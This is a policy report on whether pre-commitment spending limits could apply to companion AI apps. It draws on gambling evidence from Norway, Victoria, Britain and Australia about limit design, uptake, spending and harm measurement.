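# Spending limits for companion AI: what gambling research shows about limits, alerts and harm detection

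## What a pre-commitment limit is and why companion AI raises the question

A pre-commitment limit is a spending cap that people set in advance, with a tool that holds them to it. Governments have used such limits mostly in gambling, on slot machines and betting websites. The idea also applies to companion AI, meaning chatbot products that people use for a continuing emotional relationship such as friendship or romance. Suppose someone decides on the first of the month to spend $20 on a companion app. Two weeks later, the free messages run out late at night during an upsetting conversation, and the person pays another $30 to keep talking. By morning they regret it. A limit set on the first of the month might have prevented the second payment, depending on the kind of limit.

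Hardly anyone has tested spending limits in companion AI, so most of the evidence has to come from gambling. Companion apps differ from gambling in important ways. Their customers cannot win money back, as gamblers can, and may feel an attachment to one particular character that few people feel toward a slot machine.

### Who uses companion AI, and what they pay for

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companionship as an umbrella term for building simulated relationships with chatbots, including role-play, emotional support and personal advice. Some products, such as Replika and Nomi, are made for this purpose, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. The paper cites a count of active companion apps that rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

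Estimates of how many people use companion AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that the polling company Gallup had surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

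Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts AI companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet. That count is generous because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. The survey, directed by Rainie and Husser (2026), screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 and kept the 1,000 who met this definition. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, 9% had used it for romantic chat, 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. As a share of all adult internet users, about 5% had turned to AI when lonely and between 2% and 3% had used it for romantic chat, which is much closer to what companion apps sell.

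Use seems to be higher among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot as a romantic companion. These figures don't count paying customers, who are presumably a smaller group.

Companion apps earn money mainly through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most popular apps, buying a subscription and a little in-app currency as they went. All five apps had this virtual money, which customers buy with real money and spend on gifts and other items for the character, or on more or better AI-generated content. Some apps also limit how much users can talk with the character. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) treats these limits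 as a way to charge for the relationship itself. It uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that use a person's impulse to care for a relationship to benefit the product.

The difference between a subscription and the other purchases matters for a spending limit. A monthly subscription has a known price, and the customer usually agrees to it once. Currency, extra messages and gifts have no fixed total, and the customer can buy them during a conversation.

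### Present bias, with numbers

Present bias is economists' term for giving extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. It explains how someone can sincerely plan one thing and then do another without learning anything new.

Suppose a purchase in a companion app gives a user pleasure worth 25 right away and costs 30 later, when the card bill arrives. The user gives anything in the future a weight of 0.7. During the conversation, the pleasure counts as 25 and the cost as 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the user buys.

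If the same person faced the same choice a day earlier, the pleasure and the cost would both lie in the future. Both would be weighted by 0.7, so the person would compare a pleasure of 17.5 with a cost of 21 and refuse. The equal weights don't affect the result, because the unweighted pleasure of 25 is also less than the unweighted cost of 30. The decision changes only because the pleasure is further away.

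A limit lets the person's earlier decision hold during the conversation. If the person sets a cap the day before that is too low for the purchase, and the app enforces it, they can't make the purchase when the conversation comes. They give up 25 and save 30.

The reversal happens only in a certain range. With a cost of 30 and a weight of 0.7, the pleasure has to fall between 21 and 30:

| Pleasure from the purchase | The day before | During the conversation | Effect of a limit the person chooses |
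|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Refuse | Refuse | None |
| 25 | Refuse | Buy | Blocks a purchase the person had decided against |
| 35 | Buy | Buy | None, if the person leaves room for the purchase |

A self-chosen limit cannot prevent the spending in the last row, because someone who wanted to buy all along will set the limit high enough to allow it, or set no limit. The spending may still be harming them, for instance because they have underestimated the cost. But stopping it would require a cap chosen by someone else, which could no longer be justified as holding people to their own plans.

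The same arithmetic shows why the ease of raising a limit matters. During the conversation, buying looks better than not buying by 4. If raising the limit takes a few taps, and that nuisance is worth less than 4, the person raises it and buys. But if an increase takes effect only after 24 hours, the person is deciding about tomorrow's pleasure, so both sides of the comparison are weighted by 0.7 again and the increase is no longer worth requesting.

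Pre-commitment assumes that people can foresee their own lapses. Someone who expects to hold firm tomorrow has no reason to set a limit today. Thomas, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Review of electronic gaming machine pre-commitment features*, cite research on gamblers who overestimate their self-control because they underestimate how the lights, sounds and excitement of a venue will affect them. They also report that in Australia, around 70% of people who play gaming machines say they sometimes exceed their spending limits, and 12% do so often or always.

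Gambling researchers usually talk about "hot" and "cold" states rather than weights. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, says that people think more clearly in the cold state and intend then to keep their gambling under control, while in the hot state emotion affects their decisions. This differs slightly from present bias, because strong feeling might raise the apparent pleasure from 25 to 35 for an hour while the cost keeps its full weight. Either mechanism produces the change of mind, and a limit set the day before helps with both. An intimate conversation with a chatbot plausibly puts people in a comparable hot state, but this is an inference from gambling.

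### The design choices

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, uses the term "pre-commitment tools" for functions that let customers set limits in advance on the time or money they spend. These tools can work in very different ways.

Pre-commitment limits differ in what they count. A deposit limit caps the money a customer pays into an account in a set period. The Gambling Commission defines a loss limit as a cap on total stakes minus total winnings. It also defines a stake limit, on the total amount bet, and a net deposit limit, on deposits minus withdrawals. For example, a gambler might deposit £100, bet a total of £300 by staking winnings again, win back £240 and withdraw the remaining £40. The loss and the net deposit are both £60. A £100 stake limit would have stopped this gambler after the first £100 of bets, while a £100 loss limit would have allowed another £40 of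 losses.

Most of these differences disappear in a companion app, because customers get no money back except refunds. The remaining choice is whether to cap the real money they put in or the in-app currency they use up. Only a cap on real money corresponds to what they can afford.

The word "mandatory" is confusing because people use it for two different requirements. A law can require every customer to have a limit but let them choose the amount. This is a compulsory limit, and *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes it as the typical arrangement in European online gambling. A law can also set a ceiling, the highest limit that anyone may choose. Without a ceiling, customers may be able to meet the first requirement with limits so high that they have no effect, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of a mandatory system.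 When they gathered their data in 2013, Norway had both requirements, while Sweden was developing a system that required a limit but had no ceiling.

A limit is voluntary if customers can choose not to set one, even if the operator has to ask them to. Under the Gambling Commission's rules, operators must prompt customers to set a limit when they register or first deposit money.

When a customer reaches a binding limit, the system blocks further spending until the period ends. A non-binding limit only triggers a warning, which the customer can dismiss. In the numerical example, the warning adds a small nuisance to the purchase and perhaps a reminder of the 30. Whether that is enough depends on the person. Thomas and colleagues found that voluntary systems had limited effect where gamblers could leave the system or carry on past their limits. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Deposit limits redefined*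 explains that new British rules require gambling operators to block further deposits once a customer reaches a deposit limit. The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) moved the start of these rules from 30 June to 30 September 2026.

A binding limit restrains spending only if the customer cannot raise it immediately. Gambling sites therefore usually apply reductions at once but make customers wait for increases, which is called a cooling-off delay. Thomas and colleagues recommend a delay of at least 24 hours and say researchers still need to find out whether longer delays would work better, especially for weekly or monthly limits.

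The last choice is how much gambling the limit covers. Thomas and colleagues call a system full if everyone must register in it to gamble, and partial if customers can choose to gamble outside it. They conclude that, in theory, the best protection comes from a full system with compulsory, binding limits that covers a whole state or country and several forms of gambling. They also warn that people who find such a system too restrictive may reject it by switching to other forms of gambling or getting extra cards. The British minimum is far narrower and applies to a single account.

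Displacement occurs when a limit blocks spending and the person spends the money with another operator or on another product instead. There are hundreds of companion apps, so a user who reaches a limit in one can easily spend in another. Attachment to a particular character could make users less willing to switch than gamblers are, or it could lead them to open a second account with the same app. The gambling evidence cannot show which of these would happen.

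### Uptake, spending and harm

Claims that limits "work" can refer to uptake, spending or harm. Uptake is the share of customers who set a limit. Spending usually means the money that goes through one account. Harm means the consequences in a person's life, such as unpaid rent, debt or the breakdown of a relationship. Improving one does not necessarily improve the next, and studies often measure only uptake and spending.

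A trial by the Behavioural Insights Team with the betting company bet365 shows that changing how customers set limits can improve one result without improving others. The team invited about 24,000 customers who had no deposit limit to set one, and 861 did, which is under 4%. Some customers saw the ordinary design, while others had to write down why they were setting a limit, or write advice to another player, and later received reminders of what they had written. Fewer people set limits in the writing groups, but those who did chose lower ones, averaging about £2,400 to £2,500 against £3,021 with the ordinary design. Deposits over the following 30 days did not differ between the groups. Neither of the trial's two main outcomes was a measure of harm.

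Few gamblers usually set voluntary limits. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% chose a limit. It also describes an Australian experiment in which messages to customers raised the share who set one from 0.08% to only 0.71%. One reason for the low uptake, according to *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool*, is that customers think the tools are only for people with gambling problems.

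In both studies, gambling fell among people who set limits, compared with people who did not. The limits may not have caused all of the fall, because people who set one may already have decided to cut down. A trial that assigns limits at random, or a law that imposes them on everyone at once, avoids this problem. Neither rules out displacement, where customers move their gambling to another operator, because an operator's records cover only what customers spend with that operator.

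The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators* cites a review that found only six of 29 studies of protective tools in real gambling settings rigorous enough to interpret with confidence. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* reaches no firm conclusion on pre-commitment and repeats a warning that problem gamblers are more likely both to set high limits and to exceed them. Thomas and colleagues were more positive about results for people who used the tools, but most of the trials they examined introduced several features at once, so they could seldom tell how much of the effect came from the limit.

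Companion apps would face the same measurement problems. A company could easily show that customers with a limit paid it less. Finding out whether those customers were better off would require card or bank records that also cover other apps, and a direct measure of debt, missed bills or regret.

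## Norway: a loss limit every customer must have

Since 2016, every customer of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, has had to choose a monthly loss limit of at most NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) across all the company's games. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) describes Norsk Tipping as the first gambling operator in the world to introduce such a rule. Because the rule applies to everyone, researchers don't have to compare customers who volunteered for a limit with those who didn't, but they also have no obvious comparison group.

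Norsk Tipping runs lotteries, sports betting, gaming terminals and online casino games. A separate foundation, Norsk Rikstoto, has the sole right to offer betting on horse races. The government extended the loss limit requirement to Norsk Rikstoto in 2021. Some Norwegians also use foreign gambling sites, which have no Norwegian licence.

### From slot machines to player cards

In 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. More people were seeking treatment for gambling, and the government decided to give Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines. The private operators challenged this at all three levels of the Norwegian courts and lost (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*). A ban on paying with banknotes took effect in July 2006,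 and the machines were removed at the end of June 2007.

Terminals called Multix replaced the old anonymous machines, arriving mainly from 2009. There were only about a fifth as many, and nobody could play without a personal card. The card made a loss limit enforceable, because a central server could add up one person's losses and stop play. On the old machines, a gambler who reached a limit could have moved to the next machine.

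Engebø and colleagues used telephone surveys of about 28,000 people between 2005 and 2018 to estimate the effect on participation. They estimate that 18.7% of the population played slot machines in 2005–2007, and that 1.5% played slot machines or the new terminals in 2008–2013. The share who gambled at all fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. The share gambling on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, so most slot machine players evidently did not move to those sites. The surveys had low response rates (about 10% in June 2010) and recorded whether people gambled, which is a poor measure of harm. But the researchers also cite a study that followed 1,293 former slot machine players through the change in 2007 and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards.

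In 2014 Norsk Tipping launched an online casino, KongKasino, to draw players away from foreign sites. From the start, KongKasino required players to set a personal loss limit. The 2016 rule put all of Norsk Tipping's games under one limit.

### How the limit works

The system depends on knowing who is playing. Norsk Tipping requires customers to register and checks their identity electronically, and only paper scratch cards remain anonymous. In Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, the researchers list the restrictions on each game. The games that carry more risk have tighter caps or compulsory breaks on top of the overall limit:

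| Games | Maximum loss | Compulsory break |
|---|---|---|
| All Norsk Tipping games together | NOK 20,000 a month | None |
| Multix terminals | NOK 650 a day and 2,700 a month | 10 minutes an hour |
| Belago terminals in bingo halls | NOK 900 a day and 4,400 a month | 5 minutes an hour |
| Online casino games | NOK 20,000 a month in 2019, lower since | 90 seconds an hour |

Younger customers also have lower ceilings across all games. In 2023, Norsk Tipping set a ceiling of NOK 2,000 a month for customers aged 18 and 19. In February 2025, it added monthly ceilings of NOK 3,000 for those aged 20 and 21 and NOK 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24.

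Most people choose a limit far below NOK 20,000. The average limit fell from NOK 3,600 to NOK 3,300 in 2025, according to Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), the annual report of Norway's gambling regulator. Some of that fall may be due to the new ceilings, which forced some customers under 25 to lower their limits.

Norsk Rikstoto customers who choose no loss limit get a default of NOK 5,000 a month. A reduction takes effect at once, while an increase takes two days. But any unused part of the limit rolls over to the next 30-day period, for up to three months. A customer with a limit of NOK 5,000 who loses nothing in one period can lose NOK 10,000 in the next. The rollover weakens the limit when someone who has been gambling little starts to gamble a lot.

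Customers can also choose to add their winnings from the past 365 days to their limit. Someone who wins NOK 30,000 in March can lose all of it in October without using up any of that month's limit. Lotteritilsynet reports that 97% of Norsk Rikstoto's high-risk customers have turned this function on. They may not be putting in new money, but they can keep betting heavily for a long time. The regulator's inspection report, *Endelig tilsynsrapport ansvarlig spill Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), also criticises the foundation for proposing no new measures against the function, even though the foundation had identified it as a clear risk.

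A software fault can let customers exceed even a well-designed limit. Between December 2022 and September 2025, a fault in Norsk Rikstoto's joint betting functions let 806 customers gamble beyond their loss limits, and the regulator fined Norsk Rikstoto NOK 6 million.

### Who loses the money

Rossow and colleagues obtained the records of a random 2% of Norsk Tipping's customers in 2019, almost 40,000 people. Half of those who lost money over the year lost less than NOK 1,778. The 1% with the largest losses accounted for 17.9% of all losses, the top 5% for 39.5% and the top 10% for 52.2%. In the online casino, the top 10% accounted for 71.8%.

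Customers in the top 1% across all games lost at least about NOK 41,700 in the year, or roughly NOK 3,500 a month. The general ceiling is almost six times that monthly amount. It might stop one of these customers in a very bad month, but it has no effect on nearly everyone else's spending.

The limit does stop a few people from losing more. The largest loss in the sample was NOK 240,612, almost exactly twelve times the monthly ceiling. The pattern is clearer on the Multix terminals, where the largest loss was NOK 32,400, exactly twelve times the monthly cap of NOK 2,700. The top 1% of Multix players all lost at least NOK 31,900, so they must have reached the cap, or come very close to it, month after month.

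The Multix cap also seems to spread losses more evenly across players. The top 1% of Multix players accounted for only 5.8% of losses on the terminals, compared with 16.3% in the online casino and 30.8% on the sports betting game Oddsen. Different games attract different people, so the cap may not explain the whole gap. It is also impossible to tell from one game's figures whether a player who reached the cap carried on gambling somewhere else.

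Some customers still lose large sums under the general ceiling. In 2025, just over 5,100 Norsk Tipping customers a month lost more than NOK 10,000, a number Lotteritilsynet describes as stable.

### High limits predict heavy gambling

Tørdal and colleagues examined whether the size of a person's limit was related to their later gambling. They used the records of all 104,413 people who bet with Norsk Rikstoto in both 2021 and 2023, grouped them by the last limit each had in 2021, and compared their gambling two years later. They took risk ratings from Mentor, the foundation's own scoring system, and placed anyone with at least one moderate or high rating in 2023 in the risk group.

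| Monthly limit in 2021 | Customers | Median net loss in all of 2023 | Rated moderate or high risk in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen (default of NOK 5,000) | 15,722 | NOK 1,179 | 4.4% |
| Up to NOK 5,000 | 70,010 | NOK 746 | 2.0% |
| NOK 5,001–12,000 | 6,941 | NOK 8,578 | 20.2% |
| NOK 12,001–20,000 | 11,478 | NOK 21,167 | 46.0% |
| NOK 20,001–50,000 | 144 | NOK 22,061 | 41.7% |
| Over NOK 50,000 | 118 | NOK 17,570 | 41.5% |

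The last two groups exceed the NOK 20,000 ceiling because of rollovers and added winnings.

The limit predicts risk because people choose it to fit the gambling they already do or expect to do, so the difference between 2.0% and 46.0% does not show that low limits protect people. Suppose one customer bets heavily every weekend and picks NOK 20,000 because anything lower would get in the way, while another bets on one big race a year and picks NOK 1,000. Two years later, the first will probably still be gambling more than the second, even if neither limit ever blocked a bet.

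The losses support this reading. The typical customer in the NOK 12,001–20,000 group lost NOK 21,167 in all of 2023, which is what the limit allowed in one or two months. The limit can't have restrained many of these people much, although it may have blocked some bets in bad months. The researchers had no data on whether anyone reached a limit.

Customers who never chose a limit had a default of NOK 5,000. They were about twice as likely to receive a risk rating as the group below them in the table, who chose limits of up to NOK 5,000. This may be partly because many people in that group chose limits well under NOK 5,000. The gap also fits the idea that people who bother to choose a low limit are more cautious to begin with.

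Mentor's risk ratings are based partly on customers' loss limits, so a link between limits and ratings is partly built in. This can't explain the differences in money lost, which come straight from the betting records.

Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a compulsory cap of NOK 5,000 a month could be a valuable public health measure, because so few people with limits below that level had a risk rating. Their comparison cannot support this, since a cap would give heavy bettors the same limit as cautious ones but wouldn't give them the same habits. The cap would reduce what heavy bettors could lose with Norsk Rikstoto, which might well help some of them, but the study gives no basis for estimating how many would benefit or how many would bet elsewhere.

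### Problem gambling rose and then fell

The University of Bergen regularly surveys Norwegians aged 16 to 74 with the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 3 to 7 means moderate risk, and 8 or more means problem gambling. The figures below come from the university's *Gambling and video game problems in the general adult population of Norway*, which covers 2015 and 2019, and from *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023).

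| Survey | Moderate risk | Problem gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Problem gambling rose between the 2015 survey, which took place before the general loss limit, and the 2019 survey, three years after it. The Bergen researchers listed more gambling advertising, easier gambling on mobile phones and growth in more aggressive games among the possible causes. The surveys can't show whether the limit failed, backfired or kept problem gambling from rising even further.

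The limit also does not obviously explain the later fall, because the general ceiling did not change between 2019 and 2022. Limits may still have contributed a little, because Norsk Tipping tightened the limit on its casino games at some point after 2019 and Norsk Rikstoto's customers became subject to the requirement in 2021.

Other changes had a wider reach. Ståle Pallesen, who led the 2022 survey, named three in Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. Norwegians saw less gambling advertising after a 2021 ban aimed at foreign companies. Banks became stricter about blocking payments to foreign gambling sites. In 2019, Norway also introduced a debt register, which lets lenders see how much unsecured debt an applicant already has. Pallesen and colleagues found that people saw less gambling advertising in 2022 than in 2019 and played fewer illegal foreign games,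 which fits the first two explanations. But these changes all happened within a few years, and nobody can separate their effects with one survey before and one after.

The survey's response rate dropped from 32.7% to 26.0%. If it dropped more among people with gambling problems than among others, the survey would overstate the fall.

The 2022 survey is still the latest for the adult population, according to the Norwegian government's action plan, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029* (Regjeringen), although the plan mentions later Norsk Tipping figures that point to some increase, especially among young men. The most recent survey, *Ungdomsundersøkelse om penge og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2025* (Pallesen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), covers young people aged 12 to 17. The government cites it as evidence of a link between gambling problems and buying loot boxes, the randomised prizes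 sold in video games.

### What gamblers think, and where else they play

A strict limit is less useful if gamblers dislike it enough to leave. Norwegians seem to accept the idea, though in surveys their views of protective tools were only slightly positive on average in 2019 and slightly less positive in 2022. The most popular tools in both years were setting one's own maximum loss and getting continuous feedback about losses. People with gambling problems viewed the tools more favourably than other gamblers did.

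Only about 20% of gamblers in the 2022 survey said they had ever set a low enough loss limit, even though almost everyone who gambles legally online in Norway must have one. Many people presumably pick a limit they never expect to reach.

Tørdal and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey by Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths, in which the vast majority of Norwegian players did not go to another gambling site after reaching their limit. This was true even of high-risk players. The result is encouraging, but players may not report such moves accurately, and Tørdal and colleagues doubt whether it would hold under a much lower cap.

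Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign gambling sites took between NOK 1.7 billion and 2.1 billion from Norwegians in 2025, after winnings. Its estimate for 2024, in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2025), was about NOK 1.3 billion. *Kulturministeren om Curaçao-avsløringer* (Vikan and Rangnes, 2026), a report by the broadcaster NRK, presented this as a dramatic increase but also quoted Lotteritilsynet's warning that it could not conclude that the market had grown. Lotteritilsynet had changed its method, and the new estimate relies partly on web traffic, including visits by people under 18 to sites where players bet with items from video games.

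Surveys don't show the same growth. In the regulator's quarterly surveys, the share of adults who had gambled with foreign companies fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. A separate half-yearly survey found almost no change, at 4.5% and 4.4%. Spending could still have risen if fewer people each lost more.

Calls to the national gambling helpline are more worrying. First-time calls about gambling rose by 44% in 2025, and online casinos accounted for nearly all of the increase. Of 422 calls about online casinos, 273 concerned only foreign companies, 15 concerned only Norsk Tipping and 110 concerned both. Norsk Tipping estimates that it has 65% of the Norwegian online casino market, so foreign casinos' share of these calls is far larger than their share of spending. Foreign casinos may be more harmful, or people with serious problems may move to them after reaching their Norwegian limits.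 The 110 calls about both could involve such people, but the helpline figures don't record which company they used first.

Norway also does a lot to stop gamblers from switching to unlicensed companies. It bans payments to them, and by March 2026 it had blocked 238 websites. A spending limit in a single companion app would have none of this protection, so the amount of switching in Norway is probably a poor guide to how many users would move to another app.

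### The lower ceilings for young people

Norsk Tipping introduced its lower ceilings because of gambling by young customers in its casino. In 2024 the share of young men playing its casino games was three times that of the general population. Norsk Tipping called this particularly worrying in its annual report because casino games are the most addictive. By its own measurements, one in five men aged 18 to 25 were risk or problem gamblers. About 30% of its new customers aged 18 and 19 started with a casino game, almost double the share in 2022. Some young men have trouble with gambling before they are old enough to play legally. *Kasinobølge bekymrer ekspertene* (Johnsen, 2026) reported in November on young men who seek help soon after turning 18 and whose gambling often began in childhood.

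Lotteritilsynet says the lower ceilings seem to work well. Its main evidence is a decline in the average loss per casino player, which it attributes partly to the ceilings and partly to the messages Norsk Tipping sends to players. The company's risk index also improved among customers aged 18 to 25. But the regulator does not compare the customers who came under the new ceilings with similar customers who did not.

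An average can fall because many cautious players join. KongKasino gained almost 50,000 players in 2025 and reached 400,000, about twice as many as around 2019. Norsk Tipping's net revenue from online instant games, most of it from the casino, rose by 11%. Customers therefore lost more money in total, even though the average loss fell. The share of players with the highest risk rating in these games hardly changed, from 6.5% to 6.7%.

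Norsk Tipping was also making other changes. In November 2025 it made its self-exclusion function easier to find, and the number of people excluding themselves from KongKasino rose by 350%. It also phones customers with heavy losses, and almost half of those who received a call lowered their limits (Evans, 2026, *Study finds almost half of Norsk Tipping 'care call' recipients reduced gambling*). Earlier risk figures have a separate flaw, because the sharp drop in high-risk customers recorded in 2024 came largely from Norsk Tipping recalibrating its scoring system to match the 2022 population survey.

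For these reasons, Norway's strongest causal evidence comes from the removal of slot machines, after which participation fell sharply and the same players reported fewer problems. The loss limits, by design, cap what a person can lose with Norsk Tipping, and the Multix records show that players reached or came close to that cap. It is still unclear whether the limits have reduced people's debt or distress.

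The age rules would allow a much better test. On a customer's 25th birthday, the ceiling rises from NOK 5,000 to NOK 20,000 a month, while little else in their life is likely to change. If the lower ceiling was limiting spending, losses among the heaviest players should rise soon after the birthday. Norsk Tipping already has the records to check this. Bank records could show whether the same people spent more on foreign sites before they turned 25 than after, and the debt register could show whether they borrowed more afterwards.

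## Britain and Australia: limits that customers may choose to set

In Britain and most of Australia, gambling customers can choose whether to set a spending limit. Many never set one, and many others set one they are unlikely to reach. Researchers have used randomised trials to test ways of getting more people to set limits, or to set lower ones. Some of these changed how people used the limit tool, but none clearly reduced their later spending.

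Uptake of limits varies widely with who is surveyed. In a survey of 6,425 British gamblers, 9% had set limits. *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2022) reports that 41% of regular online bettors in Australia had a deposit limit in one survey and 32% in another. But the researchers had deliberately recruited many high-risk gamblers, and an earlier survey of all online bettors found only 13%. Uptake has been far lower on Australian gambling machines.

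### YourPlay, a card that hardly anyone used

In December 2015, the Australian state of Victoria introduced YourPlay, a card that lets people limit their spending on any gambling machine in the state. Every venue had to offer the card, but using it was voluntary. The Premier of Victoria's launch announcement, *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (2015), cited a study in which one in three players said they would use such a system.

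*Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that players used the YourPlay card for only 0.01% of the money they bet on machines in hotels and clubs in 2017/18, or $1 in every $10,000. Other voluntary schemes had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%, so the evaluators thought 1% to 5% should have been possible. About a third of hotels and clubs recorded no YourPlay betting.

Setting a limit through YourPlay was voluntary. Players who wanted one inserted the card, entered a PIN and chose a maximum loss for the day or week. The machine warned them as they approached the limit. When they reached it, play paused and they could choose on screen whether to stop or continue.

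Lack of interest explains only part of the low uptake. Researchers posing as customers made 157 visits to venues for the evaluation, and got a working card with the limit they wanted on only 24. On another 14, the card worked but had the wrong limit. On the rest, staff gave them no card, only a loyalty card, or a YourPlay card that didn't work. On ten visits, staff discouraged the researcher from joining. Venues earn money from the losses that a limit is supposed to reduce, so they had little reason to make the system work well.

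Many gamblers were put off the card because they thought it was for people with a gambling problem. Staff also reported that some customers took "track your play" to mean that the government would be watching them.

Players at the Melbourne casino used YourPlay in about 2.2 million sessions in 2018, compared with about 55,000 in all the state's hotels and clubs. The casino had machines that could run in an "unrestricted" mode, with faster spins, higher bets and automatic play. To unlock it, players needed a YourPlay card with a limit they had not yet exceeded, so they were using a tool for reducing harm to switch off other protections.

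Among the 29,992 gamblers with a daily loss limit in January 2019, the median limit was $50,000 and the most common was $1 million. Such high limits make sense because players who want to use the unrestricted machines have good reason to choose a limit they will never reach.

Between 24% and 29% of YourPlay users said the scheme made it easier to stick to their limits. It cost an estimated $57.1 million up to 2018/19. The evaluators divided the costs between the scheme's two aims and calculated a cost of about $3,940 for each gambler who was better informed about their spending and about $1,160 for each who experienced at least some reduction in harm.

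### A compulsory card with an optional limit

Victoria has since moved towards requiring the card. Parliament passed the necessary law on 27 May 2025, but the government postponed the trial planned for that May and June, according to *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (2025), a notice from the state regulator, the VGCCC. In July, the Premier of Victoria's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025) announced a new trial at all 43 venues with gambling machines in three council areas. Players there would need a YourPlay card and could set loss limits.

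The trial's optional limits caused a dispute. In *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025), the Alliance for Gambling Reform called the trial a waste of time, partly because the technology had already been running at the Melbourne casino for more than 18 months. Katherine Copsey, a member of the upper house, argued in a parliamentary question that optional limits almost guaranteed low uptake and would yield little useful data (Parliament of Victoria, *Poker machines*, 2025). The minister replied in October that the plan had always been to test compulsory cards (Parliament of Victoria, 2025).

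A minister told a budget hearing of the Parliament of Victoria in May 2026 that the trial had gone ahead in October and November 2025. A trial with this design can show whether venues can cope with compulsory cards and whether more people set a limit once everyone has a card, but not what would happen if everyone had to have a limit.

Nova Scotia had tried a similar combination years earlier. From 2012, people who played the Canadian province's video lottery terminals needed a card for a system called My-Play, but they could ignore its limit-setting tools. The province abandoned My-Play in 2014.

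Jones (2026) complains in *Ignoring the evidence* that Tasmania announced a compulsory pre-commitment card in 2022, then deferred it shortly after commissioning a study of its economic and social effects. The Australian Capital Territory now has a bill that would require every machine player to hold a verified account and set a loss limit, according to Tupikova (2026) in *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*. If the bill passes, the territory will have the requirement that Victoria left out of its trial.

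### Asking customers to set a limit

A regulator can make companies ask customers about limits without imposing any. Since 31 October 2025, British online gambling companies have had to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, and to remind them every six months to review their account. Customers can decline to set a limit, and the deposit limit rules that followed in September 2026 did not change this. The Gambling Commission has also confirmed time and loss limits on new models of gambling machines from June 2027, but exempted existing ones (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*).

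Since May 2019, Australia has required online betting companies to make customers either set a deposit limit or opt out. A limit is binding, but it applies to only one company. Companies must also regularly prompt customers to set or review a limit.

Prompting gamblers to set limits can lead more of them to do so without reducing their losses. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring tested prompts in a randomised trial of online gamblers in Finland, published in 2019. Other researchers cite the trial as evidence that prompts increase the use of limits, but it found no effect on net losses in the 90 days after customers registered.

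Prompts have much less effect on people who have already declined a limit. In the Australian trial, reported in Heirene and Gainsbury's *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, messages raised uptake from 0.08% to 0.71%. The trial covered 26,560 regular customers of four betting sites, all of whom had declined to set a limit a few months earlier. The sites randomly assigned them to receive no message or one of three, by email or inside their account. One message explained how deposit limits work, another said that most people who use them find them helpful, and the third called them a great way to manage spending.

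The wording of the messages made no detectable difference, and neither did the method of delivery after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Only about 31% of customers opened the emails, which explains some of the poor response but not most of it. The strongest predictor of setting a limit was having set one before, so the messages may have worked partly by bringing back people who had used limits in the past.

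In an earlier British trial, a larger share of customers set a limit, between 3.3% and 4.4%. Companies in that trial sent the messages to customers whose behaviour suggested a risk of harm. Those customers may have found the suggestion more relevant, and they had not all just turned down a limit.

Hing and colleagues chose their wording more carefully. They first surveyed 3,141 regular bettors, who preferred messages that were positive, addressed to everyone and tailored to the recipient. In a separate four-week trial, the researchers texted a message with these features to some participants, weekly or fortnightly. It had no effect on whether people set a deposit limit.

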